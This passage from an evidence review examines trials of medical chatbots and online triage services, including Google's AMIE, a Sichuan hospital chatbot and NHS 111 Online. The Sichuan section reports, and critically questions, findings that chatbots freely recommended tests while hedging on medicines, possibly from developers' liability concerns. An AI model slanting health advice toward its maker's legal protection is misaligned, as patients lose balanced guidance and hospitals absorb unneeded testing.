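Li and colleagues also reported that every reply in the trial was safe and free of invented information. Before P&P Care sent a reply, one program checked it for unsafe content and another for invented information, and the chatbot tried again if the reply failed either check. People also reviewed the replies. These checks are useful, but they cover only the text of the replies. The researchers did not follow participants to find out who delayed seeing a doctor, or whether the chatbot reduced visits to the crowded clinics it was meant to relieve.

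### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

The study that examined safety most closely had no comparison group. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot built on Gemini 2.5, at a Boston primary care practice. Adults with an urgent-care appointment had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

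A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes.

Of 114 people who started the conversation, 100 completed it, and the supervisors stopped none of them under these rules. This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out an uncommon danger. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 conversations.

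The patients were also relatively low-risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE could pick out an emergency among unsorted patients. The study also excluded pregnant patients and people whose main complaint was about mental health. Patients needed a computer, because AMIE did not work on phones in this study. Half of the participants were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits.

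### The preprint and The Lancet

The AMIE paper appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in The Lancet in October, with the same main figures. Some descriptions give 100 patients and others 98 because two people who finished the conversation did not attend the appointment. One was outside Massachusetts, so the law did not allow the planned video visit, and the other had recovered. Both later saw their doctors and came to no harm from the missed appointment.

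The preprint and the Lancet version differ on how often supervisors added or corrected something. The preprint described three occasions: a supervisor once asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and once corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the Lancet version reported one invented statement and five conversations in which supervisors added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) described these as corrections or additions to as many as six conversations.

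The invented statement may well be the mistake about the operation, and the five additions probably include the preprint's two clarifications. That would leave three conversations missing from the preprint's count, perhaps because the researchers later used a broader definition. By the higher figure, a doctor found something to correct or add in about 6% of conversations, even though none met the rules for stopping. That figure is the better guide for a clinic considering using AMIE without supervisors.

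Both versions report that the eventual diagnosis was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 75% of cases. In the preprint, AMIE's first suggestion matched the eventual diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90%. Brodeur and colleagues took the eventual diagnosis from patients' records eight weeks later. In 52 of the 98 cases, a clinician had made that diagnosis without a confirming test. The doctors had access to AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so some of the agreement may have come from doctors following its suggestions.

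Reviewers also compared AMIE's treatment plans with the doctors' plans, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. Neither patients nor doctors saw AMIE's plans during the study. If AMIE's less economical plans involved more tests, following them could lengthen queues elsewhere.

### Supervision and the time it takes

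Doctors found AMIE helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read the transcript and completed a survey. One rated it "somewhat harmful" because, as Hits Radio reported, it had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious. In interviews, doctors said patients arrived with clearer stories, which left more time to discuss treatment. But in another 16 surveys, the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Some doctors also complained that transcripts arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once.

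The study did not measure how long the appointments lasted. In this form, AMIE almost certainly used more doctors' time than it saved, because a second physician attended all of each conversation. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) tested a lighter form of supervision with a chatbot called Mo, in a randomised experiment with 926 cases at an existing medical advice service. A physician still had to read each of Mo's replies and rate it within 15 minutes. Patients were slightly more satisfied with AI-assisted conversations (4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42).

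Schaekermann (2026) announced the AMIE results for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Google's parent company funded the study. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether relationships were better than they would have been without AMIE. The researchers wrote that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study could not show how safe AMIE would be without such close supervision.

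### Which trials measured waiting, and which measured harm

Only the Shanghai trial randomised patients and used queueing time as its main outcome. The PreA trial compared waiting times without randomisation and found no clear difference. The Boston study checked for harm most directly, using live supervisors and doctors' ratings, but it had no comparison group and did not measure waiting. The physicians' ratings of Mo also covered safety, but could reveal only problems visible in a conversation.

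No trial here measured both waiting and harm well enough to show whether improving one had worsened the other. That would take a much larger trial, because serious harm is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 clinic patients came to serious harm through a missed or delayed diagnosis, and a chatbot doubled this to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group, 34 times as many as the PreA trial had in each group. It would need still more if it randomised whole clinics or shifts to measure waiting properly.

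## Trials in which patients get chatbot advice before seeing a doctor

PreA produced a report for the specialist. When patients consult a chatbot for themselves, they receive the advice directly and may arrive with a view of what is wrong that conflicts with the doctor's. This is now common enough that *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (MJA InSight+, 2026) offered GPs strategies for responding. Chatbot advice can change a hospital's workload even if the same number of people attend, because patients may ask for a test or refuse a medicine. Researchers have tested such advice in randomised trials in China, the United States and Germany.

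### An experiment at a hospital in Sichuan

The largest trial ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan Province. Yuyu Chen of Peking University and four other economists report it in *Directional AI Advice*.

The 179 outpatient doctors were first randomly divided into a group of 117 and a group of 62. Each adult who booked online with one of the 117 then had an even chance of receiving a link to a chatbot. Patients of the other 62 doctors never received one. Among patients of the 117 doctors, the trial compared those who received a link with those who did not. It also compared patients without a link between the two groups of doctors, which would show whether seeing chatbot users changed how doctors treated their other patients.

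The analysis covered 5,828 visits by patients who had a link, 5,838 by patients who saw the same doctors but had no link, and 6,010 to the other doctors. It left out children and people who walked in without booking, who make up about a third of the hospital's outpatient visits. The patients were 45 years old on average, and 44% were farmers.

Patients received the link when they booked, typically about a day before the visit. The link led to an LLM that a start-up had adapted for health questions. Patients used it before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17%). Compared with non-users, users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital.

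Patients with a link to the chatbot were as likely to keep their appointments as patients without one, so the chatbot did not divert people who had already booked.

### Cautious about medicines, free with tests

The researchers used GPT-4o to classify 1,192 replies from the chatbot. For each topic, GPT-4o recorded whether the reply recommended the test or treatment and whether it gave a caution, such as a warning about side effects.

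| Topic | Replies that mentioned it | Recommended without caution | Any caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| General medicines | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |

The percentages in the last two columns are based only on replies that mentioned the topic. Patients seldom raised these topics themselves. Two-thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked for a cause, and only 8.5% mentioned a test. Many patients who asked what was causing their symptoms therefore also read about tests they might need.

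The 94.5% figure depends partly on the classification rules, which counted listing tests and their purposes as recommending them. One reply coded as a clear recommendation gave advice that few doctors would object to, telling the patient to go to hospital for a blood count if a fever lasted beyond the third day.

### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The main results are intention-to-treat effects, meaning differences between everyone offered the chatbot and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it.

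| Outcome of the visit | Average, both groups | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −26.7 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −12.9 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −8.9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16.1 points |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7.0 points |

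The effects on prescriptions and tests were statistically significant. The fall in return visits was marginally significant, but not even marginally significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between patients of the same doctor.

Total spending did not change detectably. Patients' bills averaged 206 yuan before insurance, and the estimated difference was less than half a yuan. The margin of error was about 14 yuan either way, so spending could have risen or fallen by up to 7%.

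The last column of the table gives the estimated effects on people who used the chatbot. If the offer made no difference to the 83% who ignored it, the other 17% account for the whole 2.7-point rise in testing, which means a rise of about 16 points among them (2.7 ÷ 0.17). The paper describes the estimates for users as roughly five times larger than the effects of the offer, but dividing by 0.17 makes them almost six times larger.

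The assumption about the 83% may not hold. The hospital also sent patients a message encouraging them to use the tool, which could have prompted some to look up their symptoms elsewhere. Part of the effect would then have occurred among people who never opened the chatbot, and the estimate for users would be too high. An overestimate is plausible because a fall of 27 points in prescriptions is very large for conversations that were mostly one question and one answer. The estimate also applies only to the kind of patient who chose to use the chatbot.

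Nobody assessed which of the missing prescriptions patients had needed. Chinese hospitals overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the reduction was probably good for patients, but some patients may have gone without a useful medicine. Return visits are weak evidence on this, because a patient who got worse might have gone to a different hospital. The trial's public registration (Chen 2025, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*) also includes a plan to examine hospital admissions, but the paper does not report them.

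### Liability or ordinary caution

The researchers attribute the chatbot's leaning to developers' concern about liability. A developer may be sued if a patient is harmed by a medicine taken on a chatbot's advice, whereas the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their aims.

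To check whether other models showed the same pattern, the researchers gave patients' opening messages to six of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that the models would not differ so much if they simply reflected medical evidence, and that the strength of their caution must come from design.

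That argument is reasonable, but a company can make a model cautious to protect patients as well as to avoid lawsuits. Liability is also a poor explanation for the differences between models. GPT-4o recommended medicines without caution more than half the time, while GPT-5.5 was closer to the hospital's cautious chatbot. OpenAI makes both, so it would face a lawsuit over either one. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the classifier counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations without caution, and GPT-4o used them often.

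A careful pharmacist replying to the same message would probably also warn against self-medication and mention tests. The chatbot could not examine the patient and often did not know about allergies, pregnancy or other medicines. Patients can take leftover antibiotics at home without consulting anyone, but a professional has to agree to a scan first. When a patient asks what is causing a pain, a test may give the answer. The researchers did not collect replies from pharmacists or doctors, so they can't say how much more cautious the chatbot was.

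Evidence from another Chinese chatbot only partly fits the liability account. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) ran 384 consultations between simulated patients and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. According to the Australian university UNSW (2025), the cases were asthma and unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. ERNIE Bot recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% of consultations, but it also recommended unnecessary medicines in 57.8%, which a developer mainly worried about lawsuits over medicines would have wanted to prevent.

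The Sichuan trial randomised access to a chatbot, and everyone with access got the same version. Isolating the effect of the chatbot's caution would require giving some patients a version that discussed medicines and tests more evenly. The paper also does not report whether the patients whose conversations mentioned tests were the ones who later had them. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that offering the chatbot changed care, and moderate evidence that the slant of its advice was the reason. The evidence that fear of liability caused the slant is weak.

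### How doctors and patients reacted

The effects seem to have depended heavily on doctors' attitudes. Among doctors who considered patients' outside medical knowledge "very helpful", the offer raised testing by about 9 points and cut prescriptions by about 10. Among the rest, testing rose by less than 1 point and prescriptions fell by 3.5. This suggests that many of the extra tests happened because a patient asked and the doctor agreed. Fear of complaints seems a less likely explanation, because the increase was concentrated among the doctors most open to patients' ideas.

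Among patients who answered a survey, 84.5% of those offered the chatbot intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Those offered the chatbot were also less likely to be very satisfied (83.3% compared with about 86%), but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics and compared patients of the same doctor. Only 13% of patients responded, and the rate was lower among those offered the chatbot, so the answers may not represent all patients. Hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. The chatbot may therefore have made patients more sceptical of the doctor's advice without making them less likely to follow it.

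The doctors' survey had a much better response rate, 171 out of 179, but it asked for their general impressions of the patients they had seen over a month. Doctors whose patients had access to the chatbot were somewhat more likely to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly, and less likely to call them very compliant. These differences were imprecise, but better-prepared patients could plausibly be easier to understand and harder to persuade.

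Patients without a link received similar care from both groups of doctors, so there was no sign that chatbot users changed how doctors treated other patients. The difference between the groups also disappeared when the experiment ended. However, chatbot users accounted for only about 9% of online bookings with the 117 doctors, and doctors might change their habits if most of their patients arrived with the same advice.

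The chatbot may have had a lasting effect on patients. When those originally offered it returned between October and December, their visits were 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, a marginally significant difference, while prescribing was back to normal.

A further trial could help separate the influence of AI from that of any outside opinion. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) is a registered plan to send AI-generated patients to at least 288 doctors in online consultations. Some patients mention a diagnosis from AI, some mention one from a friend of a friend, and some mention neither. The outcomes include the quality of the doctor's decision and the time taken to respond. The registry entry has no results.

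### Walk-in patients in Berlin

*Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, 2025) found that using a symptom checker had little effect on the relationship between patients and doctors. The trial took place in two emergency departments and an out-of-hours practice in Berlin, where staff enrolled 442 walk-in adults whom a nurse had judged able to wait. Half were to use the Ada symptom checker on a tablet before seeing the doctor, who received a printed summary.

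The main outcome was patients' satisfaction with their interaction with the doctor, scored from 0 to 100. Among the 363 patients who gave enough answers, the average score was 78.5 with Ada and 80.8 without. The estimated difference was −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −6.3 to 1.1). The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 5 points would matter to patients. An improvement that large is unlikely, but the trial does not quite rule out a decline that large.

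Average anxiety hardly changed after people used Ada, but individual scores rose by more than 5 points for 18% of users and fell by more than 5 points for 26%. Doctors said a patient had questioned their authority in 2 of 188 cases with Ada and 4 of 184 without.

These results may be compatible with those from Sichuan. Ada gave possible causes and a level of urgency but did not discuss which medicines to take, so patients had less to disagree with the doctor about. Two in five doctors did not look at the printout. The trial was also far too small to detect a drop of 4 or 5 percentage points in the share of patients who intended to follow advice.

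Of Ada's users, 40% said it had improved their interaction with the doctor and only 2% said it had made the interaction worse. The comparison with the other group showed no improvement, so a survey of users alone would have made Ada look successful.

### Feeling prepared for a visit

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's trial of a chatbot that helps people prepare for an appointment. The chatbot asks about their health, explains what is likely to happen and suggests questions for the clinician. The control group also had a chatbot, built on the same Gemini model but with only brief instructions. The trial therefore compared a structured conversation with an ordinary one, and cannot show whether either is better than no chatbot. It also relied almost entirely on what users said.

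Of the structured chatbot's users, 73.8% felt prepared for their visit and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 57.0% and 67.1% of control users. Clinicians who read a sample of completed conversations, without knowing the study's design, rated the structured ones as more comprehensive and found no significant difference in safety. Their ratings were not significantly related to the patients' own, so how prepared patients felt was a poor indicator of how well they had been prepared.

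Most participants dropped out before contributing to these results:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Randomised | 5,960 people |
| Started using the chatbot | 1,656 people |
| Had a conversation that the analysis included | 802 people (866 conversations) |
| Answered the survey straight afterwards | 460 conversations |
| Answered the survey two weeks later | 95 conversations |
| Had seen a clinician by then | 59 conversations |

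Randomisation makes groups comparable only if researchers compare everyone they randomised. Tan and colleagues excluded conversations that were empty, off the subject or otherwise ineligible, which left 46% of the structured conversations but 37% of the control ones. Among the conversations kept, 35% of the structured ones were preparation for a specialist appointment, compared with 23% of the control ones. The gains in preparedness and in knowing what to ask remained after statistical adjustment for such differences, but adjustment can only account for differences the researchers recorded.

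Only 59 responses came from people who had seen a clinician, 13 of them in the control group, which is too few to show whether preparation changed the visit. About 70% in each group had raised the topics they had prepared. Google's parent company funded the study, and the participants were Android users already using its health app. In Sichuan, 84% of the users who rated the chatbot called it very helpful, but patients with access to it rated communication with their doctors lower than those without. They may have arrived with more questions than the doctor had time to answer.

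### More tests at a crowded hospital

None of the three trials measured how long patients waited. In Berlin, doctors were about equally satisfied with the time to diagnosis and the length of stay in both groups, but nobody reported the actual times. The Sichuan registration listed "visit length" as a primary outcome, but *Directional AI Advice* does not report whether the advice affected it. The paper gives only the hospital's average consultation length, roughly nine minutes, even though the records included visit timestamps.

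This is a serious gap, because chatbot advice could shorten consultations by helping patients describe their symptoms more clearly, or lengthen them by prompting questions about the advice. If 17% of patients used the chatbot and each of them took one extra minute, the average consultation would lengthen by only 10 seconds. But if the doctor was already busy 95% of the time, the queueing formula predicts that the average wait would grow by about 60%.

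The extra tests create work elsewhere in the hospital. The hospital handles about 900 outpatient visits a day, roughly 600 of them booked online. If it offered the chatbot to all 600, an increase of 2.7 percentage points would mean about 16 more visits a day with at least one test. Assuming that walk-in patients have tests at the same rate, the daily number of visits with a test would rise from about 207 to 223, or 8%.

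An 8% rise would hardly affect waits at a blood-test counter with spare capacity, but it would lengthen them considerably in a busy scanning room. If the room served only these patients, took 10 minutes for each and was in use 85% of the time, the formula gives an average wait of 57 minutes. With 8% more patients, the average wait would be about 112 minutes. Real scanners also serve people on the wards and in the emergency department, so the percentage increase in demand would be smaller, but those patients would also wait longer.

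If all 600 patients used the chatbot and responded as the trial's users apparently did, about 97 more visits a day would include a test. But patients who are less keen to use it might respond less.

Some of this work might replace other work. A fall of 1.2 points in return visits, if it is real, would save the hospital about seven consultations a day, or roughly an hour of doctors' time. A test at the first visit might also make a second visit unnecessary. But patients often have to go back to the doctor with their results. The Shanghai program removed that extra step, but the Sichuan chatbot could not, because it could only suggest tests.

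Being offered the chatbot hardly changed the number of later visits. Between October and December, 46% of the patients whose first visit was to one of the 117 doctors came back to the hospital at least once, with no significant difference between those offered the chatbot and the rest. The chatbot link had expired by then, so this does not rule out that a chatbot people can open whenever they feel unwell would lead them to visit more often.

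## Studies of services in everyday use

Researchers can learn more from a public website open to anyone at any hour than from the Sichuan trial about whether easily available advice leads people to use more or less care. They can follow such a service across millions of contacts, but they can rarely withhold it from a randomly chosen half of the population. They therefore have to estimate what people would have done without it, and most disagreements about these services are about that estimate.

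### NHS 111 Online and the telephone line

England's NHS 111 Online runs a version of the rule-based software that call handlers use on the NHS 111 telephone line, adapted for patients to use on their own. The most detailed evaluation uses data that end in December 2019, before LLMs, but it directly tested whether the website reduced demand on the telephone line, as hoped.

Turner, Knowles and Simpson (2021), in *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, studied 18 of the 38 areas for which they had both telephone and online data. For each area, they needed call records from the two years before the website opened there and the year after. They had to leave out Yorkshire and the Humber, which had used the website longest, because its districts had started at different times.

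The Sheffield researchers estimated how the number of calls in a month varied with the number of online contacts that month, rather than checking whether calls fell once the website opened, as an ordinary before-and-after study would. Their model allowed for a long-term trend, the season and a one-off jump at the launch. They fitted it to each area separately and averaged the results. A rate ratio of 1.05 means an outcome was 5% more common for every 1,000 online contacts in the month.

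| Outcome | Rate ratio per 1,000 online contacts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls triaged | 1.013 | 0.996–1.029 |
| All telephone calls | 1.008 | 0.992–1.025 |
| Call-backs from a clinician* | 0.946 | 0.901–0.993 |
| Ambulance recommended* | 1.067 | 1.035–1.100 |
| Emergency department recommended* | 1.050 | 1.010–1.092 |
| Primary care recommended* | 1.051 | 1.027–1.076 |
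| No service recommended* | 1.034 | 1.002–1.067 |

*Telephone and online services combined.

The website made no detectable difference to the number of calls. In an area that took about 33,000 calls a month (roughly the national total at the time divided by 38), 1,000 online contacts would have cut calls by 3% if each had replaced a call. The interval for all calls extends only to a fall of 0.8%, so at most about a quarter of the online contacts replaced a call.

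That conclusion depends on how the researchers modelled the trend. Calls had been rising for years, and the main model assumed that they would have kept rising steadily. When the researchers let the trend curve, the estimate for all calls became a fall of 3 to 4%, about what complete replacement would produce, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Four of the 18 areas also showed a fall in triaged calls. The study therefore found no evidence of relief for the phone line, but did not rule it out.

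Recommendations to use other services rose, partly because the website makes recommendations too, and these add to the total if the number of calls stays the same. Clinicians made fewer call-backs, which could mean that the website settled some problems without one. But Turner and colleagues warned that their strict definition might have missed some call-backs that online users requested.

### Why the missing control group matters

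NHS 111 Online spread across England so quickly that the researchers had no comparable areas without it. The time-series method is a partial substitute, but changes in illness can distort its results because people go online more often when they are ill. In a bad month for flu, online contacts and telephone calls would both rise, and the model's seasonal adjustment would account only for an average winter. The extra illness could then hide a real shift from the telephone to the website.

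The ambulance figures suggest that something like this may have happened. In an area of average size, a rise of 6.7% would be more than 200 extra ambulance recommendations for every 1,000 online contacts. But only about 100 in every 1,000 online sessions ended with advice to call an ambulance in April 2024, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. The website's recommendations would therefore explain at most half of the rise. The rest might be due to sicker callers, a change in the telephone service, or study areas that were smaller than average.

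Simpson, Jacques and Nicholl (2022) published the same rate ratios in a medical journal, in *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111*. They used the same 18 areas and months, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

### What online users did afterwards

The Sheffield team also surveyed 3,728 online users and 795 telephone callers. Online users were less likely than callers to say they had fully followed the advice (67.5% compared with 88%) and less likely to be satisfied (50% compared with 71%). Thirty-one per cent of online users contacted no health service within seven days, compared with 16% of callers.

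Some of the 31% who contacted nobody may have eased congestion by cancelling a plan to see a doctor after reading that their problem was minor. Others may have used the website out of curiosity or worry and never planned to see a doctor. A third group may have stayed at home despite reading that they needed care. Of 661,987 sessions completed in April 2024, only 8% ended with self-care advice, while 43% ended with a recommendation to use primary care and 21% with a recommendation for emergency treatment or an ambulance. If the pattern was similar in 2019, many of the people who contacted nobody were probably ignoring the advice.

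People in both groups also chose which service to use. Turner and colleagues found that 35% of online users did not want to use the telephone, and people with milder problems may have preferred the website. The difference between 31% and 16% therefore can't be attributed simply to putting the same questions on a screen.

The researchers calculated that running both services costs more than running the telephone line alone unless at least 38% of telephone contacts move online. The website had just over 2 million contacts in 2019, when the telephone line was taking about 15 million calls a year. Even if every online contact had replaced a call, only about 12% of calls would have moved online.

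Use has grown since then. Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026), in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, put the telephone line's volume at 20.6 million calls a year. If the website had as many sessions every month as it had in April 2024, it would have about 8 million a year. If every session replaced a call, 28% of calls would have moved online, which is still below the threshold, though both services' costs have probably changed. Callers also abandon nearly 18% of calls before anyone answers, so the website has clearly not removed the telephone queue, though it may have changed its length.

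### Later evidence on NHS 111 Online

In *A multimethod study of NHS 111 online*, Turnbull, MacLellan and colleagues (2023) interviewed 80 staff and other stakeholders in English primary, urgent and emergency care. Interviewees thought the NHS 111 services created extra work and sent some people to emergency care inappropriately. Emergency staff said they had to reassess patients. In the study's survey, people who had used NHS 111 Online reported using more urgent care services in total than people who had not.

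Staff can describe well the work that reaches them, but they don't see the people who read the website's advice and stayed at home. An emergency nurse who sees three patients NHS 111 has sent with trivial complaints in one shift can't know whether ten others cancelled a visit. People who are often ill use more health services of every kind, including websites, which complicates the survey comparison.

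*A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* (Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven, 2023) covered 28 publications and found inconsistent results on workload. Some reported a possible reduction, but most of those that addressed the question raised concerns about an increase, because cautious software sends people to a professional when they could wait. Like Salisbury and colleagues, the reviewers noted that some of the extra demand comes from people who needed care. *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First*, a study of a later English scheme, says there is little definitive evidence that online and telephone triage redirect patients away from emergency departments.

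### Counting visits avoided

Companies that sell triage tools often report how many visits their tools have prevented. They usually ask people where they plan to go, show them the advice, and count those who then choose something less urgent. A study of the Ada symptom checker in Portugal followed people beyond that choice, and its results show that this count can be misleading.

Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, studied adults who used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Before the assessment, and again after reading the result, users said what care they planned to seek. The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed users who had none.

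Of the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 (38.5%) went somewhere less urgent or stayed at home. Ada Health's *Care utilization*, a marketing page, features this percentage. But another 93 people who had not planned an emergency visit made one:

| | People |
|---|---|
| Planned an emergency visit and went | 59 |
| Planned an emergency visit and did not go | 37 |
| Did not plan an emergency visit but went | 93 |
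| Total who went | 152 |

A company that counted only changed plans would report 37 visits avoided, even though there were 56 more emergency visits than people had planned.

The study also doesn't show that Ada caused 56 extra visits. Some people who planned to see a GP probably got worse during the fortnight. There was also no control group of people who stated a plan but got no advice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds anyway. Many probably would have, since only 41% of participants used the level of care they had originally planned, and only 45% did what they said they would do after reading Ada's result. Stated plans predict behaviour poorly, so they are a poor baseline for measuring a tool's effect.

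Judging Ada by the number of visits avoided also means counting every extra emergency visit as a failure. Doctors who reviewed the records judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had not originally planned to seek emergency care. If Ada's advice led any of them to go, that may have been its most useful effect.

The participants were not typical of the tool's users. CUF's app invited 33,746 people, of whom 1,470 enrolled, and the researchers learned what 721 of them did. Enrolling meant sharing the assessment with a CUF doctor, and people planning to stay at home had little reason to do that. Among all users, the share planning self-care rose from 13.7% to 16.9% after the assessment, but among participants it hardly changed. The study may therefore have missed much of any diversion to self-care.

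The clearest change was from specialists to primary care. Half of the participants had planned to see a specialist, but only 30% did, while 16% had planned to see a primary care doctor and 42% did. Ada's advice may not have been the main reason, because slightly more people planned to see a specialist just after reading it than before. The app showed them links for booking a video consultation or another appointment only afterwards. Cotte and colleagues said they could not separate the effect of the advice from that of the links, and a health service with no quick appointments to offer might see no such shift.

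Among the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, five later needed an emergency department. The researchers compared them with 132 people who had gone straight to an emergency department, 13 of whom had to return. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison group was probably sicker to begin with, and CUF's records omit most admissions to public hospitals. *ESSENCE is a Quality Improvement Study*, AI Analytics' copy of the study's registry entry, lists Ada Health as the sponsor, and the paper names a German federal ministry as the funder. Ada Health said in its announcement of the results that patients were redirected to the appropriate setting, "instead of simply reducing demand", which describes the findings better than the percentage on its marketing page.

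The same problem affects the Australian claim, described earlier, that Healthdirect steered most callers away from emergency departments. Offering a tool to a random half of a population and counting every visit by both halves would give a convincing figure.

### Writing to the doctor

In general practice, the older question is whether letting patients write to their doctor replaces visits or adds to them. *The Impact of E-Visits on Visit Frequencies and Patient Health*, by Hessam Bavafa, Lorin Hitt and Christian Terwiesch, used records from 2008 to 2013 of nearly 100,000 patients in a large US healthcare system that was introducing secure messages between patients and doctors. These "e-visits" led to about 6% more office visits. Doctors also accepted 15% fewer new patients each month after they began using e-visits.

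Bavafa told the Wisconsin School of Business that patients may overreact to minor symptoms or describe them unclearly, and that doctors then feel obliged to see them. No software asked these patients follow-up questions, so a modern system that collects a proper history might cause fewer such visits. The second finding is probably more relevant today. Existing patients got more appointments, and people who were not yet on a doctor's list found it harder to join one. A study that measured waiting times only among existing patients would have missed this effect.

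In England, the association between online requests and patients' experience appears to depend on the design of the system. Ge and Clarke analysed 287,194 responses to a 2022 patient survey and compared practices that received many online requests with those that received few. Among practices that used a longer form with set questions, patients of the high-use practices had about 25% lower odds of reporting a good experience of making an appointment, 19% lower odds of seeing the GP they preferred and 28% higher odds of having tried self-care first. The trends were in the opposite direction among practices that used a short free-text box and a single built-in process.

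The data come from a single point in time, so the direction of cause is uncertain. A practice with overloaded phone lines may push patients towards the online form, and those patients would be unhappy with or without it. Only 170 practices used the free-text design, compared with 2,423 using the longer form. In the survey, patients reported their experience, not how long they waited for care.

### England's October 2025 rule

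Since 1 October 2025, every GP practice in England has had to keep its online consultation system open from 8am to 6.30pm, Monday to Friday. Before then, some practices switched the system off after a certain number of requests, or opened it for only a few hours. This gave them a crude way to match demand to the staff they had that day.

The UK government's *Online GP appointment requests available everywhere from today* (2025) argued that under the rule, patients would no longer have to compete by telephone at 8am, and people who needed the phone would find it less busy. It said that 6.6% of patients who cannot get through by phone end up in an emergency department. It also said one London surgery had cut waits from 14 days to 3 by adopting this approach. The Department of Health and Social Care's *GP Contract* (2025) also argued that the rule would make phone lines quieter.

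The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, objected to the rule. Its *GPs in England vote to enter into dispute with the Government* (2025) argued that online systems cannot tell urgent requests from non-urgent ones, so a serious problem could go unnoticed among many minor ones. The union also said that the rule allowed unlimited requests without adding staff to deal with them.

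The two sides disagree partly about what they had agreed. The government said that the BMA had accepted the change earlier in 2025. But the contract wording the BMA quoted limits the online service to non-urgent appointment requests, medication queries and administration, and makes the rule subject to "necessary safeguards" against urgent requests arriving by mistake. The union said that the government had not put those safeguards in place. According to the NASGP's *GPs re-enter government dispute over 2025/26 contract changes* (2025), the BMA also wanted practices to be able to divert online requests temporarily while staff caught up, with patients still able to phone or walk in. The trade magazine Pulse reported that the health department did not accept the safety concerns. Practices had to follow the rule during the dispute.

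Limiting requests to non-urgent problems relies on patients to judge urgency, which triage is meant to do for them. The 54-year-old woman in the earlier example, who thinks of her tight chest as discomfort, might well consider her request routine. Pulse reported that under a new patient charter, practices will tell people within one working day what will happen next. If she writes at 5pm on a Friday, a reply on Monday afternoon would meet that standard.

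The BMA's claim that the systems cannot tell urgent requests from non-urgent ones is too broad. It fits a plain text box well, but some systems first ask about warning signs and stop the request if the answers are worrying. The tests on written cases suggest that such questions catch most emergencies but miss some. Incident reports are the place to check whether urgent requests have gone unread in practice.

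### What happened to the number of requests

| Month | Online requests in England | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 3.4 million | – |
| July 2025 | almost 6 million | up about three-quarters |
| September 2025 | 6.5 million | up by half |
| February 2026 | 8.6 million | up 85% |
| April 2026 | 8.5 million | – |
| May 2026 | 8.0 million | – |

The July figures come from the government, and the September figure comes from Digital Health's *Online GP consultation submissions rise to 6.5m a month* (2025). The February total is from Pulse's *GPs deliver another record number of appointments, NHSE figures show*. The last two are from NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, April 2026* and *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, May 2026* (both 2026).

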